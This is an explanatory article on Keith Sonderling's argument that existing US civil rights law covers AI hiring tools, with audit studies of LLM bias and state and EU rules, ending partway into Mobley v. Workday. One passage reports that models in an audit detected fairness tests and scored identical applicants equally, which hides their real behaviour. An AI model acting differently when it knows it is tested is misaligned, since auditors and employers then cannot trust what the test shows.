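# Keith Sonderling on AI in hiring and employment discrimination law

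## Who Sonderling is, what hiring tools do and which laws cover them

Keith Sonderling, the US Secretary of Labor, argues that civil rights laws passed in the 1960s and later already govern the software employers use to choose workers, and that employers are as responsible for the software's results as they would be for a manager's. He also thinks government guidance combined with employers' checks on themselves works better than new rules for AI. He developed these arguments between 2020 and 2024 as a Republican member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination.

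### Career

Sonderling began his career as a labor and employment lawyer in Florida, where he was a partner at the firm Gunster. He told Deloitte's podcast *AI Ignition* that he defended corporations in lawsuits and advised their HR departments. In 2017 he joined the Department of Labor, where he served as deputy administrator, and for a time acting administrator, of the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces federal law on pay and family leave. There he helped build a program of self-audits, in which employers check their own practices without a government order.

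The Senate confirmed Sonderling to the EEOC in September 2020 by a bipartisan vote, according to his George Washington University Law School faculty biography, *Keith E. Sonderling*. He was vice chair until January 2021 and remained a member until August 2024. The law firm Seyfarth (2024) dated his work on AI to 2021 and described him as the first EEOC commissioner to engage with the subject in depth. In State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Keith Sonderling* (2024), a conversation at a technology policy conference, he recalled that when he began this work he had heard a great deal about robots replacing workers, and then learned that employers had for years been using software to read résumés and conduct interviews. His speeches and articles from this period give his own views, since a single commissioner does not set the agency's policy.

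He returned to the Labor Department in early 2025 as a senior adviser. That March, the Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary by 53 votes to 46, according to PLANADVISER's *Labor Secretary Nominee Sonderling Faces Senate Questions on Ethics, AI*. He became acting secretary in April 2026, when Lori Chavez-DeRemer resigned. The Senate confirmed him as Secretary on September 30, 2026, by 47 to 41, according to CBS News' *Senate confirms Keith Sonderling as labor secretary* (2026). The EEOC remains separate from the Labor Department.

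### What hiring tools do

A hiring tool is software that advertises jobs, or that screens, scores, interviews or ranks applicants, whether or not it uses machine learning. Many employers buy their tools from vendors, the companies that make or run them.

Hiring tools exist for every step from opening a job to making an offer. Before anyone applies, software can draft the job description and help decide who sees the advertisement. Some programs also edit the wording; Sonderling's example is a posting for a "coding ninja," which may put women off. Once applications arrive, résumé screeners sort them and chatbots question the applicants. Interview software may transcribe recorded answers and score only the words, but in a white paper, the law firm Jones Day describes tools that analyze facial expressions and speech patterns and then score an applicant's fitness for a job. Other tools test personality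 or reasoning. Near the end, software ranks the remaining candidates and predicts who will accept an offer and at what salary. Sonderling explained the demand to Deloitte by saying that a company that must hire thousands of people does not have another thousand employees free to interview 10,000 candidates.

Hiring tools score applicants in different ways. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, and the software records features of their play that are meant to reflect traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, the vendor trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, to distinguish at least 50 people who already do the job from random profiles in the vendor's database. The classifier gives each new applicant a score between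 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 gets a "do not recommend." About 42% of applications get that result, and because the average position draws 2,404 applications, a recruiter is unlikely to look at them again.

Newer tools may use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The employer gives it a job posting and a résumé and asks for a rating, a ranking or a yes or no.

### The statutes and the two kinds of discrimination

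Most of the relevant law comes from three federal statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) protects disabled applicants and workers. An EEOC fact sheet issued after a 2007 public meeting on employment testing applies all three to tests and other selection procedures.

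The ADA has its own rule for tests. According to the summary of the EEOC's position in Peoria Magazine's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Employment Testing*, employers must give a test in the way that best measures the skill in question, not the applicant's impairment. An interview tool that cannot transcribe an applicant with a speech impediment may measure the impairment instead of the skill.

"There's basically two ways to discriminate," Sonderling told Deloitte. Lawyers call them disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait. A recruiter can do this even with a fair screening program. In Sonderling's example, the recruiter sets its filter, with a few clicks, to show only men between 20 and 25, excluding every woman and every older applicant.

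Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately screens out a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black workers at a power plant challenged the company's requirement of a high school diploma or a passing score on intelligence tests. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a practice that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable relation to job performance is unlawful, regardless of the employer's intent. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

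A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. The applicants must first show that a particular practice rejects their group at a markedly higher rate. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity," the statutory words at issue in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in a case about a transit authority's entry test. If the employer proves this, the legal text *Disparate Impact* explains that the applicants may respond that another selection method, without a similar discriminatory effect, would also serve the employer's legitimate interests. Under the statute, they win if the employer refuses to adopt that method.

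One of Sonderling's examples shows how the steps would apply to software. An interview tool catches 99% of what a native English speaker says but only 50% of what a candidate with a heavy accent says, so the accented candidate scores lower despite giving better answers. If rejections fall mainly on people of certain national origins, the applicants can show a disparity. The employer would then have to show that the scores measure something the job requires, which is hard when the tool misses half the words. Even if it did, the applicants could propose letting candidates type their answers or having a person listen to the recording.

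The ADEA gives employers an easier defense: a "reasonable factor other than age," in the phrase that Peoria Magazine reports.

Most disputes over hiring tools will probably be about disparate impact, because unequal results are usually easier to prove than intent. Brad Kelley, formerly Sonderling's chief counsel, said in Law360's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action on AI Bias* that anyone going after AI would "probably have to use disparate impact." Federal agencies have since pulled back from enforcing the doctrine, but it is still the law, as *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Constangy, points out.

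### The promise and the peril

In the law review article *The Promise and The Peril*, Sonderling, Kelley and Casimir (2022) argued that AI can advance diversity and match people to better jobs if employers design and apply it well, but that it creates new dangers of discrimination if they do not. They therefore proposed what they called a "deregulatory approach", which relies on existing discrimination law, agency guidance and self-audits instead of new AI rules.

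Sonderling argues that AI can reduce human bias in hiring. At a think-tank event covered by the trade publication MeriTalk, he named "biased humans" as the biggest problem in HR. He pointed to research in which applicants did better after deleting signs of their race from their résumés. An interviewer sees at once whether a candidate is old, pregnant or disabled, and cannot unsee it. Software can hide such facts. It can remove names and proxies such as a graduation date (which gives away age) or a sports team, and it can give a manager the transcript of an interview without showing the candidate's face. After leaving the EEOC, he went further and told an HR conference that AI with careful design and proper use "can absolutely remove bias," according to TechTarget.

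He told the think-tank audience that the same tools can also "scale discrimination far greater than any human being." One cause is bad data. Sonderling likes to tell of a company that used a résumé program to find more people like its best workers. The program identified being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse as the strongest signs of success there. It had learned from a workforce that was already mostly male, although no one had set it to prefer men. The other danger is misuse of a sound program, and his example is the recruiter with the age filter.

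Sonderling nearly always qualifies the claim with "if properly designed and carefully used." This weakens it, because a defender can answer any example of a biased tool by saying that somebody designed it badly. Single examples therefore settle little. It is more useful to ask whether current tools treat applicants more evenly than human recruiters do, and whether their mistakes affect more people.

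### Evidence from audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested LLMs with a method that economists use on human employers. In the largest such experiment on employers, researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Employers responded to distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than to distinctively Black ones. Gao and colleagues wrote pairs of profiles identical except for the name and attached them to some 6,000 real entry-level job postings. They then had 14 LLMs decide, one profile at a time, whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

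The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored White names by 2.12 points. It advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

This is good evidence that software can lack the bias that field experiments find in human employers. It is weaker evidence that software removes bias, because a preference for Black names is also a bias and Title VII protects applicants of every race. An employer also cannot assume that one model's result holds for the next, since two of Meta's Llama models, released four months apart, differed by almost three points.

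The format of the test also affects the results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking them to rate candidates, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. Only the names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more. When several identical applications appeared side by side, the models usually recognized a fairness test and always scored the applications equally, so an audit of that design would reveal nothing. The hiring part used only 12 base résumés and could have missed small gaps, but neither audit found current models marking down Black names.

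*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidate profiles that stated race, sex and disability outright, across 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions, the kind that people normally use, chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified others. The penalty was 41% in past experiments with human employers. The same models chose Black candidates 9% more often and women 13% more often. The human figures come from other studies with other jobs, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 41% and 6% is so large that the models' penalty is probably still smaller. Sonderling's promise looks about right here only if it means less bias rather than none.

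All three audits let the model see the trait, whereas Sonderling's remedy is to hide it. The pymetrics data are a better test of that remedy because the vendor's games do not ask for a name, and the vendor also tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4 million real applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% line of the federal four-fifths rule. But of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% fell below the line by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

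Hiding applicants' identities guards against disparate treatment, but disparate impact is still possible. It is unclear whether any of these disparities broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict job performance, which an employer would have to prove at the second step of a disparate impact case. They also had race data for only about 40% of applicants and no record of how human recruiters would have judged the same people.

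Their data bear most directly on scale. Among people who applied for ten positions, the tool recommended 4% for none of them, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. In the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, rejections across companies did look independent. That contrast probably overstates the software's effect, because the experiment used equally appealing résumés, whereas real applicants differ and any two competent recruiters will turn down some of the same people. But part of the effect comes from employers sharing models. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one employer, and an applicant rejected by a shared model at one company would also be rejected by it at the next. A biased manager's decisions don't carry over to other companies in this way. The effect does have a limit. When the vendor ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models,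 every applicant was recommended by at least 52.

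## His argument that existing law is enough

Sonderling bases his deregulatory approach on the argument that hiring software, however it works, helps an employer decide whom to interview, hire, promote or reject, and that federal law already governs those decisions. In their law review article, he and his colleagues said the approach would "maintain and spur further innovation" in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework for AI. He restated the argument at length in June 2024 on the Federalist Society panel *AI Policy Roundup*.

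He gives four reasons for relying on existing laws. Every hiring tool makes or assists a decision those laws already cover. Investigators can judge a tool by its results without understanding its code. Talk of future AI laws distracts employers from their current duties. And software leaves records that a human decision does not.

### Federal law already covers the decision

Sonderling told the panel that there is "only a finite amount of employment decisions" and that the EEOC regulates all of them. A program that screens résumés does a recruiter's task, so the rules that apply to the recruiter's choices also apply to the program's. His co-author Kelley still holds this view. Kelley and Rogers wrote in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025) that existing employment laws "obviously" apply to AI tools.

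The same reasoning limits what the agency can do. Sonderling said the EEOC can regulate only decisions "until Congress gives us more authority to regulate technology." It cannot license a hiring tool or approve one before an employer uses it.

Hardly anyone disputes that existing discrimination law applies to AI in hiring. Johnathan Smith, who had recently left a senior post in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, agreed with Sonderling on the panel. He had helped draft a 2023 statement in which the EEOC, the Justice Department and two other agencies promised to enforce existing law against automated systems. But Smith thought it was harder to determine what counts as disparate treatment or disparate impact when software makes the decision, how to prove liability, and what remedy would repair the harm. He also said that the statutes need updating and already did before AI.

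A housing case shows how an old statute can lead a company to change its algorithms. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed ads for homes in majority-Black zip codes to Black users and ads for homes in majority-white zip codes to white users. Meta settled. It took down one of its algorithms and built a system that adjusts an ad's audience until it better matches the people eligible to see the ad. Smith said Meta planned to use this system for job ads too.

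So a law from 1968 changed how a machine learning system worked, which supports Sonderling's argument. But the case ended in a settlement, so it left Smith's questions about proof open. It also showed how hard such discrimination can be to detect. Smith pointed out that he, a Black house hunter, could have discovered the difference only by comparing screens with a white neighbor.

### Judging a tool by its results

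In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Bias Needs EEOC Oversight, Official Says* (2021), Sonderling said "we're going to look at the results" whether or not anyone designed an algorithm to discriminate. An investigator can count who passed and who failed without knowing how the algorithm works. Sonderling told a panel that working that out would have been a "tremendous distraction" for an agency without the resources to keep up with technology companies.

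The EEOC has long handled ordinary tests this way. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a case from 2021, the year Burrows became the agency's chair. A company had refused to hire women as truck drivers because of a test, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and the EEOC won relief for the women. The same approach would work against an AI hiring tool if the employer had no evidence that the tool related to the job.

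Sonderling's argument works less well when the employer has a defense. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law* reports a worry among legal scholars that an employer could justify a tool by showing that it selects for something the business needs, even if it does so through a proxy for race or sex. As AI spreads, applicants may also struggle to show that a method without AI would serve the employer equally well. The chapter's example is a résumé program that Amazon built but did not use. In 2015 Amazon discovered that the program marked down women. If Amazon had used it, the company could have argued that the program met a business need and had no effective alternative. That argument would have been much weaker if someone at Amazon knew of the bias, since the obvious alternative was to fix the program.

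Opaque models also make causation hard to prove. An applicant must normally identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but a model may combine hundreds of signals in ways nobody can trace. Title VII partly addresses this problem. If the applicant shows that the parts of a selection process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice, and the applicant can then challenge the tool's overall results.

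At that point opacity may hurt the employer more, because the employer has to prove that the tool is job-related. Burrows warned that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. The employer could still defend such a tool with statistics showing that high scorers do the job better. But if neither side knows why the tool disfavors a group, it is hard to say what a less discriminatory version would look like, which is the question of remedies Smith raised.

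An employer that finds disparities in its results also has to be careful how it responds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because they showed large racial disparities and it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued, treating the city's decision as intentional discrimination. Sonderling's advice largely avoids this problem because he wants employers to test and correct a tool before it affects anyone's livelihood, and the Court in *Ricci* allowed employers to consider fairness while they design a test.

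Looking at results is a sensible way to find a suspicious tool, but investigators may need technical help to win a contested case. Smith admitted that the Civil Rights Division was full of lawyers who knew "very little institutionally about how AI works," and said that agencies had begun hiring technologists. The approach also depends on disparate impact law, which federal agencies have pulled back from enforcing. Even Burrows, a strong defender of that law, calls it "not a complete answer" to discriminatory AI.

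### Whether future laws distract employers

In *Deregulating AI in HR*, a podcast interview published by the hiring-software vendor Eightfold AI, Sonderling complained that employers were "being turned in all different directions." New York City was proposing audits, Europe was drafting its AI Act and Illinois was regulating facial recognition. Many companies wanted to know how to comply with laws that did not exist yet. He told them to make sure their tools met the civil rights laws already in force, without waiting for new rules or large lawsuits.

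This is good advice to employers but a weak argument against new laws. Sonderling gave no example of a company that neglected Title VII because it was preparing for something else, and his later remarks suggest that new laws were instead pushing employers toward the checks he recommends. In 2024 he said that employers across the country were looking at New York City's law. He expected large companies to adopt the common elements of the new rules everywhere, such as applicant consent and yearly audits, because they would not run one AI system for applicants in Florida and another for those in Colorado.

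He argued more convincingly that an employer that passes New York's audit may feel a "false sense of security." The audit covers only hiring and promotion, and only race, sex and ethnicity. Federal law also protects older workers, disabled workers and religious minorities, and it extends to pay, training and dismissal.

Employers also need to know what their present duties are. Kelley and Rogers complained that federal agencies' statements on AI "do little more than confirm the obvious" point that existing laws apply, and failed to explain how. This criticism is significant because it comes from one of the inventors of the deregulatory approach. A company that takes Sonderling's advice and reads Title VII will not learn how often to retest a model that its vendor updates every month.

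### The records that software leaves

Sonderling likes to answer the complaint that AI is a black box by comparing it with human decision-making. Since the 1960s, he told the panel, EEOC investigators have tried to figure out "the black box of the human brain." People rarely admit to discriminating, so investigators take depositions, issue subpoenas and hope that somebody wrote an incriminating note on a résumé. A hiring tool gives them a record, made at the time, of what the employer asked it to look for. The record can prove discrimination, or clear an employer that used the tool properly.

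This argument is convincing for deliberate misuse. If a recruiter filters out women, the filter may appear in the log. Records are less helpful when a model has learned a preference on its own. In Sonderling's story of the program that favored applicants named Jared, a record of its instructions would have shown no sign of bias. Investigators would have needed the training data or the results. Sonderling does say that they can examine the data set, but that takes more expertise than reading a filter.

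Software has another advantage over a human recruiter: investigators can run it again. Gao and colleagues relied on this in their audit with paired profiles. A manager shown the same résumé twice can't be expected to give an honest second reading. But the test works only if the employer or the vendor has kept the version that judged the applicant. An EEOC rule requires employers to keep hiring records for one year, but it is much less clear whether those records include a copy of a vendor's model.

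The employer and the vendor keep the records, which help an applicant only after an investigation or a lawsuit has begun. Before that, someone has to suspect the tool.

### Applicants who never learn of the tool

Sonderling told Bloomberg Law in 2021 that enforcement had been hard because people "do not know that they're being subjected to this technology." On the 2024 panel he explained that this matters so much at the EEOC because the agency mostly waits for complaints. Applicants generally have 300 days to file one, and the form has boxes for age, sex, religion and so on, but none for AI. A well-founded complaint about an algorithm would be filed as, say, an age case, and the agency would have to pick it out from more than 80,000 new charges a year. He did not expect many more such cases until states and foreign governments made employers tell applicants about their AI tools.

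In August 2024 he said more bluntly that, on enforcement, "the biggest issue is disclosure" (Washington Examiner, *Employee civil rights protections at risk under AI DEI hiring discrimination*, 2024). He added that it "doesn't necessarily make sense" for companies and vendors to disclose their tools voluntarily, since a rejected candidate might blame the AI and sue.

These two remarks are hard to reconcile with the view that existing law is enough. Enforcement depends on information that employers have good reason to keep to themselves, and the *Examiner* noted that no federal rule requires applicants' consent to AI evaluation. Yet Sonderling worried on the panel that some of the rules that would fill this gap would give people judged by AI more rights than people judged by humans. Companies today rarely explain why they reject someone, and a duty to explain every automated rejection might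 put employers off useful technology. That is a fair objection to a right to an explanation or an appeal, but a much weaker one to a one-line notice that software will score the application.

Civil rights groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Upturn's *Comments on EEOC's Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* quoted his 2021 remark to argue that the agency must do more to correct the imbalance of information. The ACLU's *Letter to Chair Burrows re EEOC priorities on automated systems* (2024) asked the EEOC for "know your rights" fact sheets so that workers could seek the accommodations they need. A candidate with a speech impediment, for example, cannot ask for another format beforehand if she does not know that software will score her interview.

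Existing law offers two possible ways around the problem. One is the commissioner charge, which lets a commissioner open an investigation without a worker's complaint. Sonderling raised the idea in 2021 and hoped publicity would bring forward people with inside information, but this approach relies on whistleblowers.

The other is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that requires employers to tell applicants before obtaining certain background reports and lets applicants dispute errors. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a suit that tests whether the act covers AI scoring tools. The defendant is the vendor that interviewed Sonderling. If the plaintiffs win, he could say that an old law had required disclosure all along, although it is a consumer law that the EEOC does not enforce.

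### What new rules add before anyone proves harm

Title VII mostly operates after an employer has rejected someone. The newer rules apply earlier, and they differ in how much they demand.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion, and again each year. Employers must post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), who studied the published audits, called it one of the first US laws to regulate AI in employment. Sonderling criticized the law's narrow scope but praised the testing. He told the panel that audits done "the right way," using the employer's own data, would stop a biased tool before it affected anyone at scale.

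Law360 reported that a Cornell University study of 391 employers found only 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted the notice. The others did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use a covered tool. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. Reid Skibell, a lawyer interviewed by Law360, said that an employer can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply. Kelley and Rogers said that the city department in charge cannot start its own investigations and had reported no complaints as of 2024.

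The study, *Null Compliance* (2024), concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination. For Sonderling's side, this is evidence that a hurried AI law can achieve very little. The finding is weak evidence against mandatory audits in general, because the city let employers decide whether they had to do one.

Illinois has focused on notice. Employers there must tell applicants when AI will analyze a video interview, explain how the AI works and get their consent. A 2024 amendment to the state's Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect and requires notice when an employer uses AI in hiring, but it does not require an audit. The ban overlaps heavily with disparate impact law, but because it is state law, Illinois can enforce it regardless of what federal agencies do.

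Colorado's 2024 law is more ambitious. According to Akerman's *An Employer's Guide to Outsmarting Artificial Intelligence Liability in the Workplace*, it requires employers to act on what their audits find, and to notify every applicant harmed by an AI-assisted decision and offer them an appeal. Developers must take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, partly by telling employers how the developers' AI works. That would help with opaque models, since the information would exist before any lawsuit. But the governor signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to "fine tune" it. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the law, which was originally due to take effect in February 2026.

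The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. Vendors will have to document a tool, manage its risks and register it before they sell it, and employers will have to tell applicants when they use one. Sonderling predicted that the act would change how American companies behave, as the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had. His prediction has not been fully tested, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for hiring tools now start on December 2, 2027.

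*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law* doubts that notice rules do much about systemic bias, since telling applicants about a tool changes neither the employer's intent nor its business-necessity defense. That is correct about the legal tests. But by Sonderling's account of the EEOC, notice is also useful because it brings in complaints, and without complaints nobody applies those tests. A simple notice seems to add more, with less burden, than anything else in the new laws.

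### State laws and federal attempts to override them

As a commissioner, Sonderling had a more mixed view of state laws than his deregulatory label suggests. Rocket-Hire's *EEOC Commissioner Keith Sonderling's Take on Ethics & Regulation* reports that he expected states such as New York and California to lead, and it advises employers to consider adopting the best of those states' practices early. At the Federalist Society, he warned that extra layers of state and foreign rules could cause "a lot of compliance issues," but he ended with a "plus on the states" for encouraging audits.

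Since joining the Labor Department, Sonderling has called for clarity. In a speech on February 10, 2026, he said that "we have to have a clear framework," according to Bloomberg Government's *Punching In*, and briefly acknowledged that employers can be liable when their hiring tools introduce bias. Kelley has argued against state measures in more detail. He and Rogers wrote that some do not even define "AI," and that the resulting patchwork makes compliance difficult for national employers. In testimony to a House committee in 2026, Kelley cited his work with Sonderling and urged policymakers to clarify how current statutes apply before adding new ones.

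A patchwork of state laws does burden employers, but that supports having one national rule at least as much as having none. A federal notice requirement would also spare employers from dealing with many different state requirements.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws. According to Fisher Phillips' *Trump Calls for Federal Standard to Block State AI Laws* (2025), the president called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and suggested adding it to the annual defense bill. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set out a plan for a uniform national policy. *Current Regulations on AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) quotes his complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* advised companies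 in April 2026 to keep complying with state and local AI laws.

The administration then recommended that Congress override state AI rules that impose "undue burdens." Mondaq's *The Federal Administration Makes Legislative Recommendations for US AI Policy* points out that the proposal neither exempts state laws against AI discrimination nor offers a federal replacement for them. The proposal would also stop states from penalizing AI developers for what others do with their models, which could leave employers with more of the burden.

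JD Supra's *Preempting the Patchwork* notes that blocking the state laws would not free employers from Title VII, the ADA or the ADEA. Blocking them would bring the country closer to the system Sonderling recommends, in which those older statutes govern AI in hiring. But he had counted on state and foreign disclosure rules to bring cases to the EEOC, and without a federal notice rule, many applicants would again not know that software had evaluated them.

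States have meanwhile kept legislating and begun to extend disclosure rules from hiring to dismissal. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported in December that three states now make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs.

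## Who is liable when a hiring tool discriminates

Sonderling told Rocket-Hire in 2024 that "liability is going to be the same" for a company whether a human or an algorithm makes an employment decision. In his interview with Eightfold AI, he said employers have to watch for "discriminatory uses and discriminatory outcomes." A discriminatory use occurs when a person abuses a tool, such as when a recruiter filters out women. A discriminatory outcome is an unequal result that nobody intended, perhaps because the tool learned from incomplete data. He said the employer is liable for both. The two categories roughly match disparate treatment and disparate impact.

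### A worked example

Suppose an employer buys a résumé screener, and 200 men and 200 women apply. The screener passes 100 men (50%) and 60 women (30%). Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.6. The four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, flags any ratio below 0.8. The ratio would have reached 0.8 if 80 women had passed.

Neither a low ratio nor a high one settles the case. Sonderling complained to Rocket-Hire that people treat the rule as a "get out of jail free card," although the EEOC explained in 1979 that it is only one of several ways to test for disparate impact. In court, he said, both sides hire experts and the case becomes a "battle of statistical analysis."

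The experts would ask whether chance could explain the gap. In this example it almost certainly could not, because a tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 20,000 applicant pools of the same size. If 10 men and 10 women applied and five men and three women passed, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. If 2,000 men and 2,000 women applied and 50% of the men and 42% of the women passed, the ratio would be 0.84, which clears the four-fifths line, but chance would almost never produce that gap.

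The employer must then prove that what the screener measures matters for the job. Say it awards points for an unbroken work history, which fewer of the women have because more of them took time off to raise children. The employer could compare the scores of people it has already hired with their later performance. If high scorers did no better, its defense would probably fail. If they did better, the women could still win by showing that the employer refused to use a version that would give gaps less weight and find equally good workers.

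The employer cannot defend itself against a disparate impact claim by saying it meant no harm, because the claim concerns effects. But intent does affect what the women can recover, since federal law allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A disparate impact case mainly leads to back pay and an order to change the practice.

Now suppose a manager had set the filter to exclude women. A single qualified woman could sue without statistics. Business necessity is no defense to intentional discrimination, so the employer would have to show that the job falls within a narrow exception for jobs that require a person of one sex. In a real case of this kind, the EEOC alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. To prevent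 such misuse, Sonderling advises employers to restrict access to their hiring systems.

### Faces, disabilities and accommodations

Sonderling gave Eightfold AI two examples of how facial recognition could discriminate. A tool that rates people on how often they smile could disadvantage someone whose disability prevents smiling. A camera that detects dark skin less well than light skin could lead to racial discrimination. Under his rule, the employer is liable in both cases, but his usual method of looking at the results may not reveal either problem.

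An applicant with facial paralysis may be the only one in the pool, so there is no meaningful pass rate to compare, but the ADA does not require one. It bans selection criteria that screen out even one person with a disability, unless the employer can justify them. Pass rates by race might reveal the camera's fault, but employers record applicants' race, not their skin tone. Testing the camera on faces of different shades would be more direct, but that means examining the technology itself, which Sonderling usually calls a distraction.

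Accommodations fit neither of his categories well. In a September 2021 Miami Herald op-ed, *Artificial intelligence changing how companies handle HR*, he wrote that complying with discrimination law may sometimes require human intervention, often when disabled, pregnant or religious employees need accommodations. Employer and employee usually work these out in what lawyers call the interactive process, which Sonderling described as a conversation between "two humans." An employee may not want to tell a chatbot something so personal, and may not know whom else to tell. Sometimes the employer has to start the conversation, because a supervisor can see that a disability is causing problems at work. He doubted that an algorithm would be sensitive enough to do this.

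The op-ed was mainly about employees, such as Amazon workers whose productivity the company tracked with software. Applicants also have a right to accommodations during hiring, but an employer that has never met them is less likely to notice that they need one.

His argument shows a gap in the advice to watch for uses and outcomes. A company could check for both and still break the law, because refusing a required accommodation is unlawful even if every group passes at the same rate. But the argument does not show that a person must make every hiring decision. A form that sends accommodation requests to a trained HR employee would meet most of his concerns. Employers' duties to accommodate workers have grown since he wrote. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, requires accommodations for pregnancy, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023) made it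 harder for employers to refuse religious ones.

### Relying on a vendor's assurances

In Sonderling's view, employers can rarely shift the blame to the vendor. He told Rocket-Hire that vendors often own assessment data, but that an employer has "no defense" if it cannot produce those data for investigators. He also dismissed bias audits that use data pooled from a vendor's other customers, because the EEOC looks at how one employer used the tool for a particular job.

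The EEOC took a similar position in two nonbinding guidance documents, one on the ADA in May 2022 and one on Title VII in May 2023. In both, it said that an employer may be responsible for a tool that another company designed or runs, and for the actions of a vendor authorized to act on the employer's behalf. In the 2023 document, it suggested that employers ask the vendor whether it had checked for substantially lower selection rates among protected groups, and said that an employer could still be liable if the vendor's answer was wrong. The agency removed both documents from its website in January 2025.

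The EEOC's 2022 document also covered accommodations. If an applicant tells a vendor that a medical condition makes its test difficult and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably responsible, even if it never heard about the request. The EEOC also warned that vendors who call a tool "bias-free" have usually tested it for bias based on race, sex and similar traits. Those tests reveal little about bias against disabled people, because disabilities differ so much. One of the EEOC's examples was a chatbot that rejects anyone with a long employment gap, including a person who stopped working for medical treatment.

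Sonderling still sees value in questioning vendors. He asked Rocket-Hire's host to imagine two companies under investigation. One can explain why it chose its vendor, which skills it assessed and how it tested the tool. The other says only that the vendor promised diversity and better hiring. The first company is in a better position, especially if someone accuses it of intentional discrimination. But good records do not excuse a disparate impact, so it would still lose if its tool had a ratio of 0.6 and no proven connection to the job.

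### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether rejected applicants can also sue the vendor. Workday sells HR software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onward and that every employer turned him down. According to the *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), Mobley would click on a job ad on a site such as LinkedIn, create an account on Workday's platform and submit his details. Some employers also required a Workday-branded test, and one rejection arrived after 55 minutes.

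The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' current workers and so may reproduce past bias, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday disputes this and says its tools evaluate only job qualifications.

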